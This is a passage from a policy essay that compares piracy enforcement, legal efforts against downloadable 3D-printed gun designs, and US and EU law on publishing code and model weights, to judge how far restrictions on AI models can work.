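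Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the effort of finding a new site. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but someone who loses dozens must find an unfamiliar one, learn to use it and risk downloading malicious software. Even so, the 122 panel members who had visited the blocked sites more than 50 times a month before the blocking still made about 78 monthly visits to pirate sites of all kinds afterward, down from about 264.

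The growth of legal services may also explain the contrast between 2012 and 2014. Netflix opened in Britain only in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block, so people who lost the site had fewer attractive legal alternatives than they would have had two years later. With only three rounds of blocking, the study cannot fully separate the effect of this growth from the effect of blocking more sites. It also covers only about three months after each block, and according to an earlier version, the research centre behind it receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which represents the film studios.

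### Enforcement or Netflix?

| Action | Main result | Duration | What users did |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lawsuits, 2003 | Most heavy sharers offered over 90% fewer files | Studied for eight months | Many stopped sharing, some changed networks |
| Swedish law, 2009 | Music sales up 36% | About six months | Some bought music, then file sharing recovered |
| French law, 2009 | iTunes sales up 22–25% | No clear decline in 26 months | Some may have bought music |
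| Megaupload closure, 2012 | Studios' digital revenue up 6.5–8.5% | Studied for 18 weeks | Some bought or rented films |
| Kino.to closure, 2011 | Brief fall in piracy | Weeks | Most moved to other pirate sites |
| UK block of one site, 2012 | No lasting rise in paid streaming | One month at most | Moved to other pirate sites and VPNs |
| UK block of 53 sites, 2014 | Paid streaming up 7–12% among affected users | Studied for three months | Some turned to paid services |

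Most of these studies covered less than a year, so they cannot explain how piracy changed over a decade. Quintais and Poort argue in *The Decline of Online Piracy* (2019) that markets, not enforcement, drove infringement down. In their view, people stopped pirating when they could conveniently get what they wanted at a price they would pay.

The British figures give that view some support. In Danaher and colleagues' statistical model, use of paid streaming rose by roughly 14% in the same months of 2014 and 2015 among panel members who had never visited the blocked sites. Blocking could not have caused that rise, which is at least as large as the effect they attribute to blocking among the users it did affect. Some of the increase was probably seasonal, because the months after the block included Christmas and midwinter. But a growing service can keep adding customers every year, while a block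 has a one-time effect that may fade as users learn to get round it.

Legal services also affect how well enforcement works. A person who loses a pirate site can look for another, pay for a legal service or do without. Danaher and Smith point out that if people do without, the studio earns nothing extra and they miss the film. Enforcement therefore helps the industry when a good legal service is easily available, and more people choose that service when piracy is inconvenient. Adermon and Liang reached a similar conclusion about Sweden. They doubted the law's long-term effect and saw better legal alternatives as a possible way forward for the music industry.

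### What carries over to AI models

The harm from music piracy grows with the number of sales lost. If a tenth of the people who would have bought an album take it for free, the label loses about a tenth of its sales, and winning back half of those people recovers half the loss. The industry could therefore benefit from measures that millions of people evaded. Partial measures also help against AI misuse by many separate offenders, such as people who make synthetic sexual images.

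Enforcement against file sharing did little to stop determined people from getting music. Most of the Kazaa users whom Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked drastically reduced their sharing, but the music stayed available. If one user of an AI model could cause a disaster, restrictions on the model should be judged by whether a determined person can still get it. Model weights can spread over file-sharing networks too. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers, as a BitTorrent download.

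The people deterred by enforcement were mostly ordinary music and film fans, who saw a $3,000 settlement as a serious threat and an unfamiliar website as a nuisance. A criminal group planning a cyberattack already accepts far greater legal risks, and having to search for an afternoon would hardly deter it. File sharers also wanted something that a legal shop could sell them. Many people who download open-weight models want ordinary things too, such as programming help or a chatbot that costs little to run, and a cheap hosted model could satisfy many of them. It would not satisfy someone who wants a model because its safeguards have been removed.

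## Can the law keep gun designs from being downloaded and printed?

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, published the plans for a working pistol he called the Liberator through his group, Defense Distributed. A 3D printer, which builds objects from thin layers of plastic, could make 15 of the gun's 16 working parts, and the firing pin was a nail. The gun had to be reloaded after each shot. That same week, users began sharing the plans on the Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site that had survived a police raid and its operators' convictions.

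On 8 May the US State Department told Defense Distributed to take the files down while it decided whether posting them was an unlicensed export of weapons data. The department relied on the same munitions rules that had covered encryption until 1996. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and the department could not recall those copies.

Wilson sued in 2015, and in 2018 the government settled, agreeing to let Defense Distributed publish the files and to pay almost $40,000 of the company's legal costs. Eight states and the District of Columbia then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked publication on 31 July, a day before the announced date. But Defense Distributed had posted the files early, and people had already downloaded them thousands more times. Wilson responded by selling the plans by post to American customers, since an export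 rule does not cover domestic sales.

In January 2020 the administration moved export control of most civilian firearms from the State Department to the Commerce Department, as an earlier administration had done with encryption. Commerce normally doesn't control published information, but it made an exception for gun files that a printer can use with little further work, so posting those online still requires a licence. The states sued again and won at first, but an appeals court ruled against them in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. The ruling left licensing with Commerce. By then people had been copying the files for eight years, since the first week of the dispute.

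Meanwhile, state legislatures and federal regulators tried to regulate four other things: domestic distribution of the files, the sale of gun kits, the printers, and the making of guns.

### Banning the file

New Jersey made it a crime in November 2018 to send printable gun designs to anyone in the state who is not a licensed manufacturer. In 2026 it also banned unlicensed people from possessing the designs, according to States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*. A 2026 Washington law also targets the files. New York made it a felony to distribute the files without both a gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence, as Barros Farrar explains in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. Challengers say these laws restrict speech, but in February 2026 a federal appeals court sided with New Jersey against Defense Distributed.

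Laws restricting gun designs work best against publishers that can be identified and located. In February 2026, California and the city of San Francisco sued Gatalog, an online library with designs for more than 150 guns and accessories. A federal judge in Florida refused a request from the men behind it to block California's claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026). If California wins, the library may close or shut out Californians. Neither would remove copies already saved on flash drives or sent through encrypted messaging services.

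A ban on possession covers those private copies, but police usually need some other reason to search a computer before they can find one. The ban gives prosecutors an extra charge against a suspect they already have. It also threatens people with no interest in making guns, and Barros Farrar worries that New York's distribution offence could likewise apply to journalists and researchers who share files for their work.

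### Regulating the kits

Most of the untraceable guns that alarmed police in the late 2010s were built from kits sold by companies. US law treats one part of a gun, the frame of a pistol or the receiver of a rifle, as the firearm. That part needs a serial number and its buyer needs a background check, while other parts, such as barrels, are easy to buy. The companies shipped an almost finished frame, often with everything else needed to complete the gun, and argued that an unfinished frame was not yet a firearm. The buyer drilled a few holes at home and had a gun with no serial number, which police call a ghost gun.

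In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that treated kits as firearms if buyers could readily convert them into working weapons. Sellers had to add serial numbers, keep records and run background checks. Gun owners and manufacturers argued that Congress had never given the ATF this power. The Supreme Court rejected their argument 7–2 in March 2025, but it considered only the statute and left constitutional questions for later cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts*.

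In one of those cases, Judge Reed O'Connor of a Texas district court held on 17 August 2026 that two provisions of the rule violated the right to bear arms and were too vague for people to know when an unfinished part becomes a firearm. Schwaar (2026), in *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means*, shows that the decision was much narrower than some reports suggested, and that it did not legalise printed guns. It stops federal officials from enforcing the two provisions against Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's present and future members, and only for certain Defense Distributed frames and kits. The rule still applies to other sellers, and state laws on kits stand. Higher courts may extend or reverse the ruling.

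Even if fully enforced, the federal rule does little to limit gun printing. It exempts raw material, including liquid polymer and unformed blocks of metal, so a company can sell the plastic for a frame without a serial number or a background check. California challenged the exemption for unfinished components, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in August 2026 because the state lacked standing.

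### Did printing replace the kits?

Cities and states also sued the kit sellers, the best known of which was Polymer80, a Nevada company. Los Angeles sued it in 2021. The case settled in 2023 for $5 million, and Polymer80 agreed to stop selling kits without serial numbers in California. Facing similar suits elsewhere, the company closed in 2024. If its customers had bought printers instead, police should have kept recovering about as many ghost guns as before.

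Police records are a poor test of this because most put kit guns and printed guns in one category. The two types are also harder to separate because a printed frame may carry a factory-made metal barrel and slide.

| Place and period | Ghost guns recovered | Are printed guns counted separately? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2017 | About 1,600 | No |
| United States, 2023 | Nearly 27,500 | No |
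| California, recent annual figure | About 11,000, including devices that turn pistols into machine guns | No |
| New York City, 2020 | 10 | No |
| New York City, 2025 | 293 | No |
| 20 US cities, over five years | Up nearly 1,000% | Yes, printed guns only |

The national figures come from a Justice Department report that Lieb (2026) cites in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*. They cover guns that police submitted to federal authorities for tracing, so part of the increase may come from police reporting more of what they find. States Newsroom reports about 92,700 such guns from 2017 to 2023 and links them to 1,692 homicide-related offences. The California figure comes from San Francisco's lawsuit. State officials do not know how many of those guns came from printers, but law enforcement officials told the Los Angeles Times that kit guns are far more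 common than printed ones.

The last row is from Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for gun control, and Thubron reports it in *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*. An increase of nearly 1,000% means police in those cities recovered almost 11 times as many printed guns as before. Because the starting number was small, printed guns could increase this much and still be a minority of ghost guns.

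The most useful recent figures come from New York City. Kriegstein (2026), in *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*, reports that police seized 304 ghost guns between January and 10 August 2024, 168 in the same period of 2025 and 199 in the same period of 2026. Seizures fell by 45% in the year after Polymer80 closed, then rose by 18%. Police credit the fall to enforcement, lawsuits against sellers and state restrictions on shipping, but say they are still finding more printed guns.

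These numbers suggest that printing replaced some of the lost kits but not most of them, at least in the first year. The rise in 2026 may mean that printing is catching up. The evidence is thin, since one city's seizures also depend on where police look and how much gun crime there is. Still, the fall makes sense, because a kit buyer needed only a credit card and a drill, and many apparently did not learn how to print a gun.

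### Making the printer refuse

In December 2024 a gunman killed the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in Manhattan, probably with a 3D-printed gun, according to police. New York's governor proposed controls on printers in January 2026 and signed them into law on 27 May as part of the state budget. Lieb describes the law as the first of its kind. It requires printers to check each design and refuse to make gun parts, but only after several steps, which the state sets out in *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026):

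1. Within 90 days of the law taking effect, state agencies and the State University of New York convene a working group of experts in fields such as 3D printing, artificial intelligence and gun regulation.
2. Within a year, the group recommends minimum standards for the blocking technology. If it finds the technology infeasible, the process stops until the group changes its mind.
3. Within nine months of receiving the recommendations, the state's criminal justice agency issues binding rules.
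4. One year after that, nobody may sell or deliver a printer in New York without the technology.

The law sets no fixed starting date. Its deadlines add up to about three years if everyone uses all the time allowed, which fits Lieb's report that the mandate will begin in 2029 at the earliest.

Before each job, a detection algorithm would compare the shape of the object with a library of known gun parts, and the printer would not make anything too similar. The state may build this library itself and include scans of seized weapons. The rule also covers computer-controlled milling machines, which cut parts out of solid material.

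A separate provision, *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), sets the penalties. The attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales and order the proceeds returned, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. A "gun industry member" also owes $5,000 for each product sold unlawfully. That term comes from another New York statute, on firearms businesses, so a court may have to decide whether it includes an ordinary printer company. Buyers who hold both a gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence can get permission to own an unrestricted printer.

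Bill Decker chairs the Association of 3D Printing, which supports the legislation, yet he told Lieb that "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print them elsewhere. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, cites printing professionals who say nobody can build the technology. Rory Mir of the EFF worries that harmless objects will be mistaken for gun parts, since a pipe can resemble a barrel and an S-shaped wall hook can resemble a part that makes a rifle fire automatically. If the check runs on a company's servers, every user's designs also pass through them.

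Even a low error rate could block many harmless prints, because gun parts are a tiny share of what people make. Suppose New Yorkers submit a million designs, of which 100 are gun parts. An algorithm that catches 99% of gun parts and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would stop 99 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects. The manufacturer could make the algorithm less sensitive, but then more altered gun parts would get through.

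A check for gun designs is also hard to enforce on printers that run open-source software, because their owners can remove it from the code. Fabbaloo's *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* warns that the law could make such machines unusable in the state and lead some brands to leave the market. A rule on sales also does not change the printers people already own, which Lieb reports are estimated to number more than 3 million worldwide.

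Supporters answer that the basic method already exists. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which makes software for searching 3D shapes, says the technology is mature and ready for this use. His company could profit from a mandate, but such software could plausibly match an unaltered copy of a well-known design. Recognising a part that someone has disguised or split into pieces is much harder. Supporters also accept that some people will get round the block. According to Barros Farrar, they reason that the added trouble would discourage most would-be gun makers.

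That argument fits some of the recent cases. This spring San Diego police found printed guns and spools of printing plastic in the home workshop of a 16-year-old boy they describe as a would-be school shooter. A block might stop a teenager who simply downloads and prints a popular design. But police say this boy was also making guns to sell, and someone that committed might look for a way around the block.

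### California's weaker version

California's Assembly Bill 2047 was originally stricter than New York's law. The version that passed the Assembly in May 2026 banned sales of printers without blocking technology from 1 March 2029, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It also criminalized disabling the technology to make guns.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker bill on 26 September. Its sales restriction can take effect only if ASTM International, a private standards organisation, first publishes a standard for the blocking technology, according to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026). The state's Department of Justice must start checking for a standard by July 2027. If it finds one and decides that the standard shows the technology is feasible, it has two years to set requirements, and the sales restriction begins a year later. If ASTM has not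 published a standard by July 2029, the department may stop checking, and the mandate may never take effect.

The legislature therefore passed a ban that takes effect only if a private body acts, which it has no duty to do. This spares manufacturers from a rule they cannot meet, but it also lets the state announce a restriction years before anyone knows whether it can work. That is the hardest question, and both states have in effect left it for a panel of engineers to answer later.

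In July 2026 the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence asked three large 3D printer manufacturers, Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge, to adopt blocking technology voluntarily, according to Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026). If a few companies like these added it to their standard printers, buyers far outside New York and California would get the block too. In October San Diego County instead sued a maker of printing plastic, Polymaker, alleging that the company deliberately marketed the plastic for illegal guns. The same plastic is used for toys and spare parts, so the case depends heavily on how Polymaker advertised it.

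### Punishing the maker

Federal law has long allowed people to make a gun for their own use without a licence, but a growing number of states do not. In New York, making a ghost gun or a major component of one is a class D felony. In May 2026, Colorado banned using 3D printers to make firearms, large magazines and rapid-fire devices. Lieb reports that Everytown counts 11 states that generally prohibit printed guns and six more that require serial numbers on them.

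These laws avoid most of the technical problems. A court does not need an algorithm to recognise a gun presented as evidence, and people who print pipes or wall hooks do not risk prosecution. But people can print guns in private, so the police usually learn of one after a tip, a sale or a shooting. The threat of prison may deter a hobbyist who wants to stay within the law, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning a murder, which carries a far longer sentence.

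### What a gun file and a model have in common

A person with a gun design still needs a machine, material and enough skill to make the weapon, much as a person with model weights needs hardware to run them. A government that has lost control of either file can still regulate what people need to use it.

The printer and plastic needed to make a gun are cheap. According to San Francisco's lawsuit, a suitable printer costs about $200 and a spool of plastic costs $20 to $30. According to San Diego's, a person with a printer can make a working gun in under nine hours. Small AI models can also run on cheap hardware, but the largest ones need far more expensive equipment.

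The maker's skill matters less as designs improve. The Liberator was crude, and one of the copies the ATF tested in 2013 shattered when fired. By 2020 hobbyists had published plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun intended for people in countries where even gun parts are hard to buy. One skilled designer can save thousands of other people the work, and so can a team that publishes an AI model without its safeguards.

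Printed guns are also physical objects that police can seize, count and sometimes trace. Researchers in Australia have found that the plastics used in 3D printing can carry chemical signatures that may link a weapon to its source. Someone who runs a model on a private computer may leave no comparable evidence, so a government would find it harder to know whether a restriction on AI was working.

The gun kits also have a counterpart in AI, the websites that sell access to models without safeguards. The kits spread because anyone could order one from a company and do what had been a job for skilled hobbyists. The lawsuits against those companies preceded the one clear fall in the New York figures. The websites likewise serve people who could not set up such a model themselves. Their operators have customers, payment accounts and usually rented servers, all of which are easier to find than a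 copy of the weights.

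## May a government forbid the publication of code or weights?

New Jersey's ban on sharing files for 3D-printing guns survived a court challenge in February 2026, mainly because the challengers had said too little about what their files contained. US courts have still not settled whether a government may forbid people to publish a file because of what a machine can do with it. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and lawyers have argued since the 1990s about whether software is speech. Weights are a harder case because a developer publishes them much as an author publishes a text, but nobody can read them.

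### What the government must prove

A court first asks whether the First Amendment covers the activity. A law against robbery, for example, is not a restriction on speech, even if the robber is making a political point. If the amendment applies, the court decides how strong a justification the government needs (the level of scrutiny). Rules that prevent publication in advance, known as prior restraints, face separate tests.

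| How the court sees the rule | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| It restricts no speech | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim |
| It targets something else and burdens speech incidentally (intermediate scrutiny) | A substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and no more burden than that interest requires |
| It targets speech because of its content (strict scrutiny) | A compelling interest, and a rule tailored narrowly to it |
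| It forbids publication in advance (classic prior restraint) | A direct, immediate and irreparable threat |
| It requires a licence before publication (administrative prior restraint) | Clear standards, a fast decision and prompt review by a court |

The usual test for intermediate scrutiny comes from a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card in protest. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government needed people to keep their cards for reasons unrelated to his message. Governments often win under this test and usually lose under strict scrutiny.

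Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat a secrecy rule for AI research as a classic prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. They expect a licensing scheme for releasing models, which is also a prior restraint, to fare better because a developer refused a licence would have a procedure for challenging the decision.

Classic prior restraints rarely succeed. In the best-known exception, a federal judge in 1979 stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information.

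### Three rulings on code

Programmers can read source code, but a computer cannot run it until another program translates it into object code, which people rarely read. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the appeals court's opinion in the gun-file case, Krause (2026) reviews three older rulings, all of them narrower than "code is speech", the phrase campaigners often use to sum them up.

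Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it, but the State Department refused him a licence for either. In 1999 two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel sided with him. They relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely and to check one another's work. The dissenting judge called encryption source code a building tool. The majority expressly left open whether object code is speech, although Mark and Scher read the ruling as denying that it is. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* therefore binds no court, although judges still cite it.

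Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit went further than the Ninth and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. What the code could do affected only the level of scrutiny, which the judges set at intermediate. They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

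A publisher can establish that code is speech and still lose, as Eric Corley did in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Corley ran a hacker magazine and posted a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. The film studios sued him under a copyright law that bans trafficking in such tools. The Second Circuit accepted that both source code and object code could convey information to a programmer. But it held that the law targeted the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a film, and that this function is not speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order that barred Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to it, although the program was by then widely available online.

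*Corley* is probably the most useful of these precedents for a government that wants to restrict weights. The court upheld a ban on publishing a file, not just on using it, even though others had already copied the file and the court treated it as speech.

### What the New Jersey ruling decided

New Jersey's law covers digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed argued that all computer code is speech. Writing for a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, Krause rejected that claim, holding that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with "no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Whoever invokes the amendment must show that the law burdens a use of code that communicates ideas. The opinion lists five things for a court to consider:

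1. the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
2. how people use it in context;
3. who is communicating with whom, or with what machine;
4. whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
5. what it communicates, if anything.

The panel also rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code to music. A score has no purely functional use, whereas code can carry out a task without expressing anything. The judges found navigational charts a closer comparison, since charts convey information but courts have treated them as technical products.

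The challengers lost before the court had to apply the test to any particular file. They listed many file formats in their complaint without explaining which ones a printer could use. They also included plain text files about federal gun laws, though New Jersey does not restrict such files. The court therefore could not tell which files the law affected. The challengers also did not explain what the restricted files expressed, beyond asserting that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". The trial judge had offered them a chance to add details, but they declined.

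Cody Wilson, the company's director, disputes this account. He told Courthouse News Service (*Third Circuit backs New Jersey's crackdown on 3D-printed gun code*, 2026) that his side had described the files and what they did, and he accused the judges of evading the question.

Both sides have found support in the ruling. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) treats it as a strong precedent for bans on gun files. Everytown, which had filed a brief supporting New Jersey, overstates the ruling in its headline, since the court never decided whether the law would survive if the files were speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling also improved technology companies' chances, because the court confirmed that the First Amendment can cover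 code.

Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the Third Circuit considers the code's function too early. They say a court should first accept that code conveying information is speech, as the Sixth Circuit did, and consider its function only when judging the government's reasons. The order matters because a publisher who fails at the first stage loses before the state has to justify its law. Blackman and Flores also report that a federal court in Florida adopted the five factors two weeks after the ruling and refused a publisher temporary relief.

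New Jersey at first declined to respond to the petition. The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) shows that the Court requested a response on 24 September and that the state filed its opposition on 25 November. By 2 December the Court had not decided whether to hear the case. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) points out that one justice can prompt such a request, so it is only a modest sign of interest. The petition also raises a separate dispute about whether the case belonged in Texas, so the justices could take the case without addressing code.

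### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that there is no general right to distribute weights. He says weights are unreadable and serve mainly to make a computer produce outputs, whereas people use source code to explain ideas to each other. He adds that an object does not become speech merely because someone can learn from it. Selling padlocks, for example, is not speech, even though taking one apart may be the best way to learn how it works.

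He allows for two exceptions. First, a restriction might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models at all, just as a government could not ban a video game by calling it object code. Most people use models through online services, though, so they do not need the weights. Second, publishing weights as a protest against regulation would be expressive, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

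Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that weights may be protected speech even if people cannot read them. The First Amendment protects music and pictures, though nobody can read the pits on a CD or the raw data of a digital photograph. He also compares a language model to an anthology, because its developers choose which texts to train it on and how much weight to give each. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. The Supreme Court said in 2024 that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is expressive.

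The anthology argument probably goes too far. A photograph file reproduces the picture its maker chose, and an anthology presents the texts its editor selected, but a model's weights mostly produce new text in response to whatever a user asks, including text the developer never imagined. The developer's choices do shape the model's tone and opinions, so a law that banned models for their political slant should face strict scrutiny. But a law against releasing models that can help people make biological weapons isn't necessarily aimed at an opinion. Paradis limits his argument to language models, so it would not give the same protection to a model trained on proteins.

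Rozenshtein's argument also has a weak point, because researchers download weights to study how a model works and publish modified versions for others to check, much like the peer review that helped Bernstein. The Third Circuit's factors would let a court treat the same file differently depending on who shares it and why. A laboratory that shares weights so colleagues can test a finding could plausibly show an expressive use, but a company that offers them for customers to run would struggle to do so. A ban with an exception for controlled research access would therefore be easier to defend than one without.

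Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and Trevino and Nikolich (2026) argue in *Securing the Weights* that it should not protect weights. If they are right, the government has far more freedom to restrict weights, the part of a model most useful to an attacker, than to restrict a paper describing how to train the model.

The EFF, which represented Bernstein, argues more broadly that free expression requires access to tools such as language models. It made this argument when objecting to the 2026 export order that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic shut down both models altogether to comply. The EFF also argues that officials can easily abuse export controls that lack clear standards, though it accepts that serious cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules.

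That order concerned served models, so the EFF's argument does not establish a right to publish weights. It better supports a right to use a model. Someone who asks a chatbot to edit an essay or explain a law is writing and receiving ordinary language, and can no longer do so when the government closes the service. A ban on releasing weights still lets people use the model through its developer. So an order against a served model may be harder to defend in court than a ban on releasing weights, though it may be easier to enforce.

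How the government chose its target also matters. The EFF argues that other companies' models had similar abilities but faced only voluntary testing, and that the order may have been another attempt to punish Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, a court temporarily blocked separate sanctions that the EFF describes as retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A judge who suspects retaliation is unlikely to accept security as the real reason for a rule, even one that would be lawful if it applied to every comparable company.

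### Why US export law exempts published files

A large exemption in American export rules makes many of these arguments unnecessary. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations mostly don't cover "published" technology and software, meaning material that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. Posting a file on a public website is enough to publish it. The exemption keeps the department from licensing journals and textbooks, which would be an obvious prior restraint. It also means officials don't have to try to keep public information from foreigners.

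Under the exemption, a company may need a licence to send a controlled file to one foreign customer, but not to put the same file online for the whole world. The Commerce Department can make exceptions to the exemption, as it did in 2020 for printable gun files, and some published encryption software also remains under its rules. It could try to exclude weights too, but developers would probably challenge the change as requiring a licence for speech.

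The Biden administration chose not to forbid the publication of model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, was the first US export control on weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies, but it did not apply to open-weight models, however powerful.

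The exemption for published information already favored leaving open weights unrestricted, and Commerce also judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. In July 2024 the NTIA had advised the government to monitor open models but not yet restrict them. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, because a foreign buyer who was denied the closed model could download the better open one. Each release of a more capable open model would therefore have reduced the range of closed models the rule covered.

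On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the framework, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, including its control on weights, and would not enforce it. Officials said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with countries it placed in a lower tier. No court had ruled on the weights control, so its withdrawal is not evidence of whether it was constitutional.

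### The European exemption and its limit

The European Union also exempts open models from some requirements, but withdraws the exemption in cases where the US rule would have kept it. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model openly may skip the first two, largely because publication already reveals much of what those documents would contain. They must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

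To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model. Weights with a ban on commercial use do not qualify, even if anyone can download them.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, but the developer can contest the presumption. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack, whether or not they publish the weights.

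| | US weights control, January 2025 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Powerful closed model | Licence needed for many exports of the weights | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| Powerful open-weight model | Exempt | Same duties as a closed model |
| Ban on publishing weights | No | No |

The EU AI Act does not forbid publication, but it lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could stop publication if it came before release, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. European law also protects free expression, but it allows limits that are necessary and proportionate. Because European judges apply this test instead of the American levels of scrutiny, they may uphold a rule that American courts would strike down.

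### Which restrictions are safest in court

In the United States, government restrictions are most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge when they apply to acts and equipment. A government can punish people for breaking into computers or making illegal guns without deciding whether the software they used was speech. Mark and Scher also regard the hardware that models run on as outside the First Amendment. Requiring companies to guard unreleased weights against theft should also be fairly safe from challenge, because it does not stop anyone who wants to publish.

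A limit on releasing weights is riskier but could well survive in court if it covers only models with a dangerous ability that testers can measure and treats every developer equally. It should also set deadlines for officials and allow a quick appeal. Congress would probably have to pass it, because the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a major new power. Legislation takes time, and an emergency order issued during a public scare is likely to lack most of these features.

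Rules milder than a ban are not always easier to defend in court. A duty to publish safety information compels a company to speak, and Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws imposing such a duty may also violate the First Amendment. Rules about what a chatbot may say are more vulnerable. TechFreedom, which campaigns against such rules, argues in *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* that most current proposals target content and would fail strict scrutiny. Bans on publishing research papers or readable source code are the least likely to survive a challenge, since they come closest to the censorship that the rule against prior restraint exists to prevent.

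Timing affects whether a ban is legal as well as whether it works. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that its rule would reduce a real harm. The Second Circuit accepted that an order against Corley was still worthwhile after the DVD program had spread, but the government dropped its case against *The Progressive* once the information was public. If thousands of people had already downloaded the weights, officials would have to explain what harm a ban could still prevent.

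## What is a restriction worth if determined people can get round it?

Officials who ban a file that is already circulating usually argue that the ban makes the file harder to find and use, so some people give up. Political scientists who study censorship call this added difficulty "friction". Its value depends on who gives up, how much harm they would have done, and what everyone else loses.

### Why small obstacles stop many people

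Someone who wants to use a banned tool has to find a copy, learn to run it, perhaps pay for hardware, and wait. They also risk prosecution and damage to their reputation, since an employer or a bank may avoid anything involving an illegal tool. People give up when the trouble outweighs what they hoped to gain. Someone who wants an unrestricted chatbot out of curiosity may stop after one failed search, but a ransomware gang can hire a programmer to get one running.

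Lawmakers who want to increase the legal risk often raise the penalty, but people respond much more to the chance of getting caught. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's research review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) reached this conclusion and found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters more crime. One likely reason is that many offenders don't know the penalty or don't expect to face it. A 10% chance of a $10,000 fine should therefore deter more people than a 1% chance of a $100,000 fine, although both cost an offender $1,000 on average. Sweden's 2009 law against file sharing soon lost most of its effect because copyright owners rarely used it. Police rarely learn what someone runs on a home computer, so a longer sentence for possessing a banned AI model would probably change little.

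Friction can also work without punishment. In *Censored* (2018), a study of the Chinese internet, Margaret Roberts argues that the government makes forbidden material awkward to reach, for example by blocking foreign websites, but rarely punishes ordinary people for reading it. Getting round the block with a VPN takes little money or time, but Roberts found that only a small minority of city residents used one.

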